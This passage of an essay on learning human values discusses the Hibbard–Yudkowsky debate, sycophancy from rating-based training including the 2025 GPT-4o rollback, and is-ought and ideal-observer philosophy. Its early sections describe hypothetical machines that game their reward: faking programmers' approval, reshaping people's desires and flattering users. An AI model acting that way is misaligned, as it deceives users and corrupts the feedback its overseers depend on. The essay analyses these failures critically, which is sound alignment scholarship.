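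Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army, which he retells in *Magical Categories* (2008). Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of forest with camouflaged tanks and 50 without. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather. He never found an original source for the story and says it may not be true.

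In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligent machine, they could also build one that recognised human expressions better than people do. His public response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), adds that Yudkowsky's example contradicts itself, because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human face.

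Yudkowsky replied in an email of 6 June 2006 that the tank network seems stupid only because we know what the researchers wanted. A network the size of a galaxy could have learned the same thing from the same photographs. A more intelligent machine also wouldn't look over its code and hand it back to the programmers if the code did the wrong thing, because the machine *is* the code.

### Telling things apart and sorting them

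A week later, Yudkowsky clarified the disagreement. He accepted that a superintelligent machine could easily tell a smiley face from a smiling person, since even a simple program can detect that two images have different pixels. But deciding which images count as happiness requires a rule, and many rules fit the training examples.

A small example shows how many. Suppose we describe pictures by three features: whether they show a living face, whether there is a mouth that curves upwards, and whether the picture is life-size. There are eight possible combinations, and since each can count as happiness or not, there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort them. The training examples cover three combinations, all life-size:

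- living faces with upturned mouths, which count as happiness;
- living faces without upturned mouths, which don't;
- objects such as boats and cars, which don't either.

Five combinations remain, so 2⁵ = 32 rules fit every example. Half count a tiny smiley face as happiness. A learning method biased toward simple rules may well select one of these, because "an upturned mouth" is simpler than "an upturned mouth on a living face".

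Real images allow vastly more rules. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into two groups. No realistic training set comes close to narrowing these down to one, so the result depends heavily on which rules the learning method favours. A network that learned to find tanks from the same photographs would have seemed just as stupid if the Army had wanted a weather detector.

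In an email of 15 June 2006, Hibbard agrees that "classify" is a better word than "recognise", but not that the problem is serious. He argues that people see different examples while growing up, yet agree well enough about what counts as a human being to understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications will learn to agree with them wherever there is a consensus, such as that a tiny smiley face is not a person.

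Hibbard is right that nothing prevents a machine from learning the human category. But he needs the machine's reward to depend on that category, and knowing what people mean by "happy" doesn't guarantee this. The "super-intelligent lawyer" he worried about in 2001 may understand what the legislators intended and still exploit what they wrote. Likewise, a machine could know what its trainers wanted while its reward depended on a simpler rule that fitted their examples. An intelligent machine could therefore still make what looks like a mistake about smiley faces.

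### Letting people correct the machine

Hibbard had already changed his design by the time of this exchange. In a 2004 paper, which he quotes in his emails, the machine has two learning processes. One learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with its classifications. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded when people are happy by the standard the first has learned. The machine never stops learning what happiness looks like. In an email of 7 June 2006, Hibbard rejected the original plan to build a fixed standard into the machine.

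This is an improvement. In the small example, one person could rule out 16 of the 32 remaining rules by pointing to a tiny smiley face and saying "that doesn't count." People could make more corrections as new cases came up.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs. A machine in training can't fill a galaxy with smiley faces, so it never receives the correction that they don't count. Once it can, an enormous number of tiny smiles outweighs a few frowning programmers. The new design relies on signs of agreement, but the machine can produce those too. It might manufacture things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

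Another weakness of the design is that, according to Hibbard's description, the machine counts agreement from whatever it *currently recognises* as human. If it mistakes a doll for a person, the doll's recorded "yes" counts as a human correction and confirms the mistake.

How serious this is depends on how quickly machines become powerful. In an email of 26 May 2003, Hibbard wrote that he expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and a very rapid rise in intelligence, which would leave time to find and correct many errors. Yudkowsky worried that a machine might improve itself so rapidly that people would have little chance to correct it between when it was harmless and when they could no longer control it.

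Hibbard later acknowledged part of the problem in his 2014 book, calling it a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which a machine must be powerful to learn human values accurately but needs to know those values before it can be ethical. Building machines gradually makes this easier, because a moderately capable machine can learn a moderately good version of human values while people can still switch it off.

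Asking for agreement can't settle some cases. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family disagreed about whether to withdraw life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece wouldn't help a machine decide whether withdrawing it was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece faced that question. People had to work out what they thought, and many reached different conclusions. In such a case, Hibbard's consensus doesn't exist before people have argued about the question, and it may not form afterwards.

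### What language models change

Current chatbots support Hibbard on one point, since they will almost certainly say no if asked whether a galaxy full of tiny smiley faces is a galaxy full of happy people. Hibbard's 2014 book suggested that work on machine translation pointed to a way of specifying human values, because people express their values in language. Heylighen (2026) similarly argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge as they learn statistical patterns in human writing.

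Text also describes many cases that no camera has recorded. People have written about euphoric drugs, brain implants and machines that misunderstand wishes, and the argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky has been public for two decades. We can no longer safely assume that a machine will become advanced without encountering the idea of a tiny smiley face.

But a chatbot's answers about happiness are separate from the reward in its training. Engineers could take a model that understands happiness very well and train it to collect hearts. It could still explain why a heart isn't the same as a benefit, but the training would make it more likely to write whatever earns hearts.

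Heylighen argues that language models have no goals of their own and take their goals from users' prompts. If so, they lack the drives for survival and dominance that feature in many stories about dangerous machines. But a chatbot without its own goals could still flatter people if flattering replies earned higher scores during training.

Engineers can also use a language model to provide the score. In the example of the man with the cough, they could describe each option to the model and have it predict how happy the man would be. The dolls would then score badly, but the drug would still score well, because the model would correctly predict that it makes him happiest. To avoid this, the engineers could ask which option is best for him. That question requires a judgement about what is good, and the model will have learned its answer from what people have written on the subject.

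### Whether constant bliss counts as happiness

Robin Lee Powell, a participant in the 2006 discussion, raised the problem of the drug. Hibbard had listed six conditions for a stronger version of his proposal, including accurate recognition of human emotions, models of what makes each person happy in the long term, and extra weight for unhappiness. Powell thought a machine could satisfy all six by finding people's pleasure centres and leaving them switched on.

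Hibbard's reply of 8 June 2006 distinguishes long-term life satisfaction from immediate pleasure. We call people satisfied with life when they are active, have love and meaningful work, and enjoy intelligent conversation. A person whose pleasure centre is always on doesn't fit that description. The machine would learn to recognise life satisfaction from people, so it wouldn't classify that person as satisfied either.

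Powell replied that he would refuse to do that to anyone because he cares about what people say they want, whereas the machine's only goal is to make them happy. Hibbard answered that what people say is a very important part of how they express their emotions, so a machine that understood emotions would take it into account.

Hibbard's answer changes whose reaction the machine relies on. The person with the active pleasure centre may feel wonderful and say so, but other people looking on deny that this is a satisfying life. The machine now has to follow onlookers' opinions about how people should live, even when those opinions conflict with the affected person's feelings.

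This may be a better standard, but it protects people only while spectators hold that opinion. Hibbard wanted the machine to keep relearning what counts as satisfaction, because human expressions of happiness may change. If the machine could persuade everyone that constant bliss is the best life, it would be right, by its updated standard, to stimulate their pleasure centres.

### Changing what people want

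Yudkowsky (2008) generalises this problem in *Morality as Fixed Computation*. Suppose a programmer builds a machine that follows the principle "Do what I want" and understands exactly what he wants. The machine's score depends on both how strongly he wants something and how much of it exists.

| What the programmer wants | What exists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 of X | 20 |
| X, weakly | 30 of Y | 0 |
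| Y, strongly | 20 of X | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 of Y | 60 |

The numbers fit a rule that counts only what the programmer wants, multiplying the quantity by 1 if the desire is weak and by 2 if it is strong. If he weakly wants X and X is hard to get, the machine can give him 20 of X and score 20. Or it can alter him so that he strongly wants Y, then make 30 of Y and score 60. Yudkowsky suggests that Y might be iron atoms. In both cases, the programmer gets what he wants and the machine makes no mistake about his desires.

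Yudkowsky considers three repairs. If the designers cap the score or make the machine ignore how strongly a person wants things, it still scores best by making the person want something it is certain to obtain. If they forbid it to change the person at all, it can't talk to them, because conversation changes people. If they forbid only certain kinds of change, it has a reason to look for other ways to change the person. Yudkowsky concludes that, as a general rule, nobody can patch a design like this.

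That conclusion is stronger than his three examples can support, because in all of them the machine searches very thoroughly for the highest score and has great power over people. A weaker machine might do little harm if its designers ruled out the worst kinds of influence. But the examples show that a machine can satisfy people's desires perfectly and still do something terrible to them.

He explains the underlying mistake by comparing two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, an ordinary calculator works out the sum, and it can be wrong. The other works out what it will itself display, so any answer it displays is correct, even 7. He thinks people deciding what to do resemble the ordinary calculator, because they ask questions such as how to save their friends from harm, and they can get the answer wrong. If they were asking only what they will end up wanting, any desire would be as good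 as any other, and they would happily accept an operation that made them love iron atoms.

A reader objected that people do change their own desires to make them easier to satisfy. Some learn to live simply by studying ascetic philosophies, and many would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader replied that these people change some desires to serve deeper aims that they keep. Someone who takes the pill may do so because she already wants to be healthy. But the machine's score gives no weight to anything she wanted before the change.

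Hibbard hoped for some changes of this kind. In 2003 he expected machines to learn that tolerant people are happier than intolerant ones, and to promote tolerance as a result. Most readers will like that example, but by the same reasoning machines would promote obedience if obedient people turned out to be happier than independent ones.

The same problem affects a machine that learns from spectators. Suppose Policy A from the earlier example is in force, and a machine's score is how many of the hundred spectators prefer the current policy. It could raise its score from 40 to 60 by switching to Policy B. It might score even higher by keeping Policy A and leaving the sixth person, who is at −6, out of the description. Or it might spend a year persuading the spectators that people like the sixth person don't matter.

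Leaving out the sixth person gives the spectators a false belief, so they may change their minds when they learn the facts. The year of persuasion changes their standards, so they may still prefer Policy A even when they know everything about it. A survey at the end of the year would show that the machine had predicted their approval correctly.

### Approval at the user's expense

A chatbot can win approval in a harmful way without changing anyone's values, by taking advantage of what people already like, such as hearing that they are right.

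In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, a few days after release because the update had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had trained the update using a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. It believed that these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it's unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

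Ratings can become misleading even if users keep rating replies the same way. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of candid replies and 70% of flattering ones, and only 5% of a chatbot's replies are flattering at first. Out of 1,000 replies, 570 candid ones and 35 flattering ones get a thumbs-up, so about 94% of the thumbs-ups go to candid replies. Engineers might reasonably take a thumbs-up as a sign of good advice.

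They then train the chatbot to get more thumbs-ups, and 80% of its replies become flattering. Now 120 candid replies and 560 flattering ones get a thumbs-up, so the candid share of approved replies falls to about 18%. The overall approval rate rises from 60.5% to 68%, which looks like progress. Heylighen describes the general pattern, known as Goodhart's law: the more people use a measure as a target, the less reliably it measures what they care about.

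A flattering answer can also affect the user's later judgement. The woman who asked whether she was right to stop speaking to her brother may feel more certain after the chatbot agrees with her. She may then describe the quarrel more one-sidedly the next time, and be more annoyed by a reply that takes his side. Researchers can't detect this from her ratings, because she rates the chatbot using the judgement it has affected. To find out, they would have to randomly assign people to a candid or a flattering chatbot and compare something other than their satisfaction, such as how accurately they can state the other person's side.

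## Why a description of approval does not yield a norm

Suppose engineers have solved the problems in the last section. Their model predicts exactly how many informed people with nothing at stake will approve of any policy, and nobody uses it to influence those people. Its predictions, however accurate, are still descriptive claims. We would still need to know whether we can infer what a government ought to do from a description of approval.

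### Hume's complaint

Hume raised the problem at the end of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise*. He writes that every moral theorist he has read begins with ordinary statements about God or human affairs, then suddenly switches from "is" to "ought". Readers hardly notice, but the switch matters because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation". Hume argues that theorists should therefore explain how this new relation can be deduced from others that are completely different, which they rarely do.

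Hume was arguing against people who thought reason alone could tell virtue from vice. He thought we needed feeling for that, so he wasn't dismissing human reactions. But having a feeling is different from having a record of one. A spectator appalled by what Policy A does to the sixth person doesn't infer her verdict from the premise "I am appalled", but someone who has only the hundred votes has to reason from premises of that kind.

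### Prior's counterexample

In its simplest form, the modern thesis is that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a normative conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion can't be false when its premises are true. The logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960 that the simple thesis is wrong:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

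The argument is valid because an "either/or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. Classifying the conclusion as non-normative doesn't save the thesis, as Pigden (2025) explains in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book by the philosopher Gillian Russell. If the either/or statement is non-normative, we can use it as a premise and add another non-normative premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. It follows that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is normative. So the simple thesis fails whichever way we classify the statement.

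We can do the same with the two policies. "Most spectators prefer B" entails "Either most spectators prefer B or the government ought to adopt A". But nobody would use this argument to defend Policy A, because anyone who accepts the premise already knows that the first half of the conclusion is true and learns nothing about the second.

Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, builds this observation into the thesis. He argues that no valid argument has non-normative premises and a *relevantly* normative conclusion, meaning one with real implications for what ought to happen in the situations the premises describe. Prior's conclusion has such implications only if tea-drinking is uncommon in England, which the premise rules out.

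Singer rejects the seemingly simpler option of limiting the thesis to plain conclusions of the form "she ought to do this", using an example that Russell credits to Gideon Rosen. Let "flurg" mean to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. It follows from "Lauren is in front of children" that Lauren ought not to flurg. This conclusion is plain, but it doesn't help Lauren work out which acts to avoid.

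Singer can prove his version. He treats the meaning of a sentence as the set of combinations of facts and normative standards that would make it true. With two possible facts and two possible standards, there are four combinations:

| | The correct standard requires A | The correct standard requires B |
|---|---|---|
| Most spectators prefer B | 1 | 2 |
| Most spectators prefer A | 3 | 4 |

"Most spectators prefer B" is true in combinations 1 and 2, and it is non-normative because it allows both standards. "Either most spectators prefer B or the government ought to adopt A" is true in 1, 2 and 3, and it is normative because it allows 3 but excludes 4. But someone who accepts the premise that most spectators prefer B has excluded both 3 and 4, and both standards are still possible in the remaining combinations.

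The general proof works in the same way. The conclusion of a valid argument is true in every combination in which its premises are all true. If non-normative premises are true in combination 1, they are also true in combination 2, so the conclusion must be true in both and can't support one policy over the other. This assumes that the premises are consistent, since anything follows from a contradiction. Further observations of the spectators can rule out rows of the table but not columns.

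### What the barrier theorems prove

Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* reaches a similar result by a more general method. She calls a sentence normative if it can go from true to false when we keep all the facts the same and change only which possible worlds count as ideal. She proves that non-normative premises never entail a normative conclusion, unless their truth guarantees that the conclusion will stay true whichever worlds count as ideal.

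Prior's first argument falls under this exception. If tea-drinking is common in England, his either/or conclusion is true no matter what is ideal. His second argument isn't a counterexample either, because its premises are normative when taken together.

The exception also covers a more useful kind of argument, in which facts about what is possible rule out an obligation. Many philosophers believe that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, and the government can't carry out Policy A, then it has no obligation to adopt it. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, used a related inference, from what is necessary to what is obligatory, as an objection to an earlier theorem that had no such exception. But these arguments don't help a government that could carry out either policy.

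Russell's method also proves that statements about the past don't entail substantive statements about the future, and that statements about particular cases don't entail general ones. In *Barriers to entailment* (2023), she argues that the case for Hume's thesis is as strong as the case for these two barriers.

The comparison also limits what we can conclude from the thesis. Nobody infers from the barrier between past and future that claims about tomorrow are neither true nor false, and Pigden points out that the barrier between "is" and "ought" likewise gives us no reason to think that moral claims are neither true nor false. The barrier is also compatible with the idea that non-moral facts fix the moral ones. Even if a policy that does to someone what Policy A does to the sixth person is necessarily wrong, it isn't wrong as a matter of logic, so we couldn't deduce that it was wrong from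 a description of that person's misery alone.

### Moore's open question

Hume's problem is about which conclusions follow from which premises. People often confuse it with an argument that the philosopher G. E. Moore published in 1903, which is about what "good" means.

Moore argued that "good" doesn't mean the same as any description of the kind "approved of by most disinterested people". Someone who understands all of the words can still wonder, "Most disinterested people approve of Policy B, but is it good?" By contrast, anyone who asks whether a bachelor is unmarried hasn't understood the word "bachelor". Moore used this argument against John Stuart Mill, among others.

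The standard reply is that two terms can differ in meaning and still name the same property. Before modern chemistry, it was an open question to competent speakers whether water was H2O, even though it was. Moore's test might therefore show that "good" and "approved of by most disinterested people" differ in meaning without showing that they name different properties.

This reply defends only the possibility that goodness is a kind of approval. Chemists had evidence that water is H2O, because that composition explains how water behaves. Someone who identifies goodness with approval needs reasons too, and has to say whose approval counts and under what conditions.

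Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a newer version of the open question. He argues that even if there are facts about what we ought to do, knowing them doesn't settle what to do. A minister might learn that "ought" refers to whatever most disinterested people approve of, and that they approve of Policy B. She would then know that she ought, in that sense, to adopt it, but she could still ask whether to do so, especially if she thinks those people are callous.

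Redefining "good" doesn't solve Hume's problem either. If "good" means whatever most spectators approve of, then "B is good" follows from the votes. But it then means only that most spectators approve of B, and someone can accept that and still favour Policy A.

### One set of facts and two norms

To get from facts about people's reactions to a conclusion about what ought to be done, we need a bridge premise, which is a normative premise that connects the two. The example of the two policies allows at least these arguments:

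| Fact | Bridge premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of happiness is 4 under A and 3 under B | The government ought to maximise the sum of happiness | The government ought to adopt A |
| 60 of 100 disinterested spectators prefer B | The government ought to do what most such spectators approve of | The government ought to adopt B |

Both arguments are valid and both facts are true. Since the government can't adopt both policies, at least one of the bridge premises must be false, but we can't tell which from the facts. If the votes for B rose from 60 to 99, someone who wants to maximise happiness would still choose A. Someone who follows the majority would still choose B even if the five people who gain under A became ten times happier, as long as most spectators still preferred B.

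A program can rank B first without a bridge premise, because a ranking is only a prediction or a summary of data. Somebody who proposes to use the ranking to decide what to do needs that premise.

This premise can be hard to see in AI research. Following an analysis by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the common practice of training machines on people's preferences: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality consists of maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that fitting a machine to preference data is a sound way to make it safe. We could accept all three and still ask whether the machine ought to promote the values people currently have. For example, a community might value excluding outsiders, and its preferences might represent that value perfectly.

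Developers also make normative judgements when they clean up the data. Suppose a gambling addict keeps choosing to bet. A developer may want to discard those choices because they don't reflect what he really values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that the preferences themselves can't justify this. To distinguish an authentic preference from a distorted one, the developer needs a view of what makes a human life go well. Even then, discarding the distorted preferences doesn't show what to do with the rest.

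### Whether more data would help

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies Hume's point to the main methods for teaching machines human values. He writes that the same recorded choice could express a deep ethical commitment, a momentary whim, social conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the machine. He concludes that no amount of behavioural data can resolve this ambiguity, because the ambiguity is between what people chose and what they ought to choose.

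This treats two different problems as one. Whether a choice was a whim or a commitment is a descriptive question that more data can help answer. Researchers could ask the spectators again a month later, check that they had understood the policies, and let them vote in private. Even if they found that all 60 who chose B were sincere, well informed and deeply committed to protecting the worst-off person, they still wouldn't know whether that commitment was correct. Spizzirri is right that more data can't close the gap, but his list of possible motives doesn't show this.

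Asking people about the bridge premises doesn't close the gap between description and norm either. Suppose 70 of the 100 spectators say that governments should follow the majority and not maximise happiness. To conclude that governments should do so, we would have to assume that they ought to follow whichever principle most people favour. A defender of the greatest sum of happiness rejects that assumption too. Spizzirri similarly argues that "meta-preferences", or preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values, are themselves values that people disagree about.

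Developers can instead assume a normative framework and use data only to fill in the details. In an "assistance game", for example, they assume that the person being helped has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and they design the machine to learn that function by interacting with the person. Spizzirri thinks this doesn't close the gap between description and norm, because the assumption that human values are a utility function is already a normative commitment.

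The gap between description and norm does move, but the claim that people have a utility function can also be purely descriptive. It can even be false, for instance if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The normative step is the instruction to maximize the function. This instruction is a bridge premise between description and norm, and learning the function more accurately does not support it.

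Spizzirri takes another objection to utility functions from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, no single function can represent them completely. Suppose a spectator can't say whether Policy A or Policy B is better, and still can't say after we raise the happiness of the five people who gain under A from 2 to 2.1. If she had thought the policies exactly equal, this small improvement should have made her prefer A. A utility function can't represent her view, because it gives each policy a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A program that learned from her choices might record her as almost indifferent, although she may care a great deal about both policies.

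A machine trained on human data could still behave well despite the gap. Its developers might choose the right bridge premise, through good judgement or luck, and the data might then fill in the details accurately. The gap means only that the data couldn't have justified their choice. Spizzirri makes the broader claim that these methods can't by themselves keep a machine aligned as it becomes more capable. To support this claim, he also relies on Berlin's view of values and on the argument that powerful machines will change the world in ways that make any fixed description of our values outdated.

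He also concedes that if there are objective moral facts, aligning a machine with them becomes a problem of estimation, which requires evidence but not deduction.

### Reactions as evidence

The fact that the sun has always risen gives us very good reason to expect it to rise tomorrow, even though we can't deduce that it will. As Singer says, his proof is about deduction, so it leaves open the possibility that people's reactions are fallible evidence of what is good.

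*Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument* defends the view that non-moral beliefs can justify moral ones by themselves. Someone who sees that an old man has collapsed in pain seems justified in thinking that something bad has happened and that she ought to help. The philosopher William Frankena held that such reasoning always relies on an unstated moral principle, for instance that injurious acts are wrong. But few people believe that *every* injurious act is wrong, so their judgements probably don't rest on that principle. A more careful principle, such as "injurious acts are wrong, other things being equal", is harder to justify than the judgement it is supposed to support.

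Lewis Carroll showed why we can't demand a further principle for every inference and at some point just have to draw the inference. In his dialogue, the Tortoise accepts an argument's premises but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept another premise, that if the first premises are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise still won't accept the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and so on forever.

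Carroll's argument shows that we don't have to believe a bridge premise before every moral judgement, but it doesn't show which inferences are good. One person may infer "B is better" directly from "most people approve of B", while another infers "A is better" directly from "A has the greater sum". Neither uses an extra premise, but they disagree, so at least one of them is reasoning badly. Magnus and Mandle, in *What Kind of Is-Ought Gap is There*, compare the gap with the problem of induction and argue that we can describe our reasoning in a way that forbids the step from "is" to "ought" or in a way that allows it. They consider the choice between these descriptions practical rather than logical. A programmer deciding whether to trust the votes has the same problem whether the step from "approved" to "better" is a premise or a rule of inference, because a bad rule can mislead as badly as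 a false premise.

The votes' value as evidence depends on how reliable the spectators are. Suppose there is a fact about which policy is better, and each spectator independently has a 60% chance of preferring the better one. A 60 to 40 vote for B is then (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely if B is better than if A is. Someone who started out undecided should become almost certain that B is better. If each spectator has only a 50% chance of being right, the same votes are no evidence either way. At 40%, they are equally strong evidence that A is better.

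The evidence is also weaker if the spectators don't make their mistakes independently. Suppose they form five groups of twenty, and everyone in a group copies its leader. The vote then reflects the judgments of only five people, three against two. If each leader independently has a 60% chance of being right, this result is only 1.5 times as likely when B is better as when it is worse. A machine that learns from millions of people who have all read the same misleading article may have very little evidence.

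To use reactions as evidence, we have to assume that people are more likely to approve of something if it is good than if it isn't, and that they don't all make the same mistakes. This assumption is weaker than the premise that governments ought to do whatever most people approve of, because it allows the majority to be wrong. But it is still partly normative, since it rules out any moral standard by which people are usually mistaken.

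This assumption is hard to check. When Cui and colleagues tested whether faces revealed how well a simulated taxi was doing, they knew how many points each event was worth. Nobody has a similar set of known values for public policy. We can start with easy cases, such as torturing someone for fun, and check that spectators disapprove. But we need moral judgement to know the right answers even there, and spectators who get the easy cases right may still be unreliable when total welfare conflicts with the interests of the worst-off person.

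We can sometimes detect errors in people's judgments without knowing the right answer. Suppose 30% of spectators change their choice when we describe the same two policies in a different order. If the order doesn't affect which policy is better, each of these people must be wrong once, so the spectators are right at most 85% of the time across both votes. We can therefore use behavioural data to set an upper limit on people's reliability, but never a lower one, because people who always give the same answer may always be wrong.

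Learning from the reactions of the people affected requires a different assumption, that their feelings are evidence of how well their lives are going. This is fairly safe to assume about the sixth person's misery, but the earlier example of the euphoric drug shows that good feelings can be misleading.

Reactions also lose their value as evidence if a machine can produce them at will. If the machine could have persuaded the hundred spectators to approve of either policy, their approval would be just as likely whichever policy was better.

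## Whether corrected approval could settle what is good

If people's reactions are only evidence of what is good, we need to know how reliable they are, but nobody has a list of correct answers to check them against. Some philosophers think there are no correct answers apart from the reactions, because an act is wrong *because* certain observers would disapprove of it in certain conditions. On this view, finding out how those observers would react is enough to find out which acts are wrong.

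A theory like this is itself a bridge premise, so it needs an argument. Its defenders also have to say which observers and conditions count, and the hundred spectators who read a description of the two policies may not qualify.

### The comparison with colour

These theories follow a comparison with colour that Harman describes. A wall is white because of how it looks to people with normal eyesight in daylight. On this account, to be white just is to look a certain way in those conditions. Sayre-McCord emphasises that daylight's special status therefore doesn't come from revealing a colour we could identify in some other way. Hutcheson and Hume thought about wrongness similarly.

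Harman points out that the theory should be about how observers *would* react. Eighteenth-century philosophers didn't always see this. George Berkeley thought that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound only because God hears it, but a simpler answer is that anyone standing nearby would have heard it. In the same way, a murder that nobody discovers can be wrong because observers would condemn it if they knew.

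But observing something can change it. Harman imagines a red object that turns green whenever someone puts it in good light, so it would look green to normal observers there even though it is red. Similarly, suppose a lie does 5 units of harm and 4 of good, but would do another 3 units of good as an example if impartial spectators considered it. They might approve of the lie even though it does more harm than good if they don't consider it. Harman suggests that spectators could judge the act as it actually was, ignoring the effects of their own attention, but he suspects that other versions of the problem would remain.

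Colours and acts also differ in how we judge them. People have to look at a wall to experience its colour, but they can judge an act from a description, even if nobody has performed it. The description is therefore one of the conditions under which they judge, and a misleading description can distort their judgement, as bad light can distort how a colour looks.

### Firth, Lewis and Ben-Moshe

In 1952, the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. His ideal observer has six qualities:

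- It knows every non-moral fact.
- It can picture all those facts at once, as vividly as if it were perceiving them.
- It has no personal interests at stake.
- It has no emotions, such as love or jealousy, towards particular people.
- Its reactions are consistent.
- It is otherwise a normal person.

Firth admitted that any plausible description of such an observer "will be a partial description of God".

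Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, begins with ordinary people instead. Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't doesn't value them. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible. Loeb (1995) explains the appeal of similar theories about what is good for a particular person. They connect a person's good to what motivates her, even if she isn't fully informed, because we can ask what would motivate her if she were.

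In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe thinks Firth's observer is so unlike us that it's unclear how we could know its reactions or why we should care about them. He builds on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who only has to be sympathetic, know enough about the case and have no personal stake in it. Ordinary people can develop this standpoint from their dealings with one another. For example, a child whose mother praises a drawing may enjoy the praise less once he considers that his brother drew it. Later, he may want the opinion of someone other than his mother even on his own drawing.

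A spectator who develops this way may still share his society's prejudices. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a second stage, in which people learn more about those whom their society disregards, imagine being them, and come to see those people's interests as equal to their own. The result is a "universal" spectator, who considers everyone an act affects.

His example is John Newton, an English captain of slave ships who later became an abolitionist. In 1788, Newton countered common claims about Africans by describing what he had seen when he lived among them, including nights when he slept safely in a house full of goods with only a mat for a door. He also asked readers to imagine the terror of captives who had never seen the sea. Newton's writing shows how information and sympathy can support an argument against slavery, but not how much either changed his mind, because he had also converted to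 Christianity.

### Why Hume's standpoint isn't ideal

Ben-Moshe's preference for a human standpoint has a precedent. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, argues against the common reading of Hume as an ideal observer theorist. An ideal observer would respond to a person's actual effects on everyone, whereas Hume's spectator considers only a trait's usual effects on the people around whoever has it.

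Sayre-McCord thinks Hume was right to limit the spectator in this way, because people need a standard they can share. Suppose two parents disagree about whether a strict teacher will do her pupils more good than harm over their lives. Asking what an all-knowing observer would think won't help, because each parent will expect the observer to agree with their own guess. They have a better chance of agreeing about how strictness usually affects children.

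Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we only have to predict the ideal observer's reactions. A zoologist can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. To do so, we can gather the relevant facts, ask other people to point out our biases, and learn from people of exceptional moral character, such as Dorothy Day, who spent her life helping the poor. Our predictions will sometimes be wrong, but we can know things without being certain.

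Kawall also argues that an ideal observer theory explains what makes acts right and doesn't also have to be a method for making decisions. This is a good answer to the objection that an ideal observer's verdicts are unknowable, but it doesn't give the two parents a way to settle their disagreement, which is what Sayre-McCord wanted from a standard. Sayre-McCord concedes, though, that people's best estimates of an ideal observer's reactions might sometimes be enough to resolve a dispute.

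Hume's standpoint also has a drawback. Someone who already thinks everyone's pleasure matters will see no reason to consider only the people nearby. Sayre-McCord replies on Hume's behalf that this person has to explain why we should care about those beyond the reach of our sympathy.

### Whether acts are good because observers approve

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether good acts are good because the gods love them, or the gods love them because they are good. All three theories replace the gods with observers and require the first answer, that acts are good because the observers approve of them. The observers must therefore approve for some reason other than the acts' being good.

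Sympathy can provide that reason. A sympathetic observer dislikes Policy A because it makes the sixth person miserable, and her dislike then makes the policy wrong. But if the misery is her reason, why not say that the misery itself makes the policy wrong, whether or not anyone would object? This question doesn't arise for colour, because nobody has reasons for seeing a wall as white.

A defender can answer that the misery and the observers' reaction both help explain why Policy A is wrong. The wall's surface reflects light in a certain way, and this counts as being white because of how it looks to us. Similarly, misery might be the feature of Policy A that makes it wrong, while the observers' reaction explains why misery matters morally. This position is consistent, but that doesn't show that misery wouldn't matter morally without observers.

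David Enoch, a moral realist, asks why these theorists correct people's reactions at all. We check a watch in good conditions because doing so helps us learn the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If there is no moral fact independent of people's reactions, it isn't clear why an informed reaction should count for more than an ignorant one.

Ben-Moshe replies that our ordinary practice already includes these corrections. We discount praise from people who have misunderstood what we did or who have something to gain. Since our first moral assessments consist of approval and disapproval, he thinks it reasonable that corrected assessments consist of corrected approval. But we also discount ignorant or biased witnesses when we want to know who committed a crime, and who committed it doesn't depend on what witnesses believe. Our practice is therefore also compatible with Enoch's view, which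 Ben-Moshe doesn't claim to have refuted.

### Describing the conditions without moral terms

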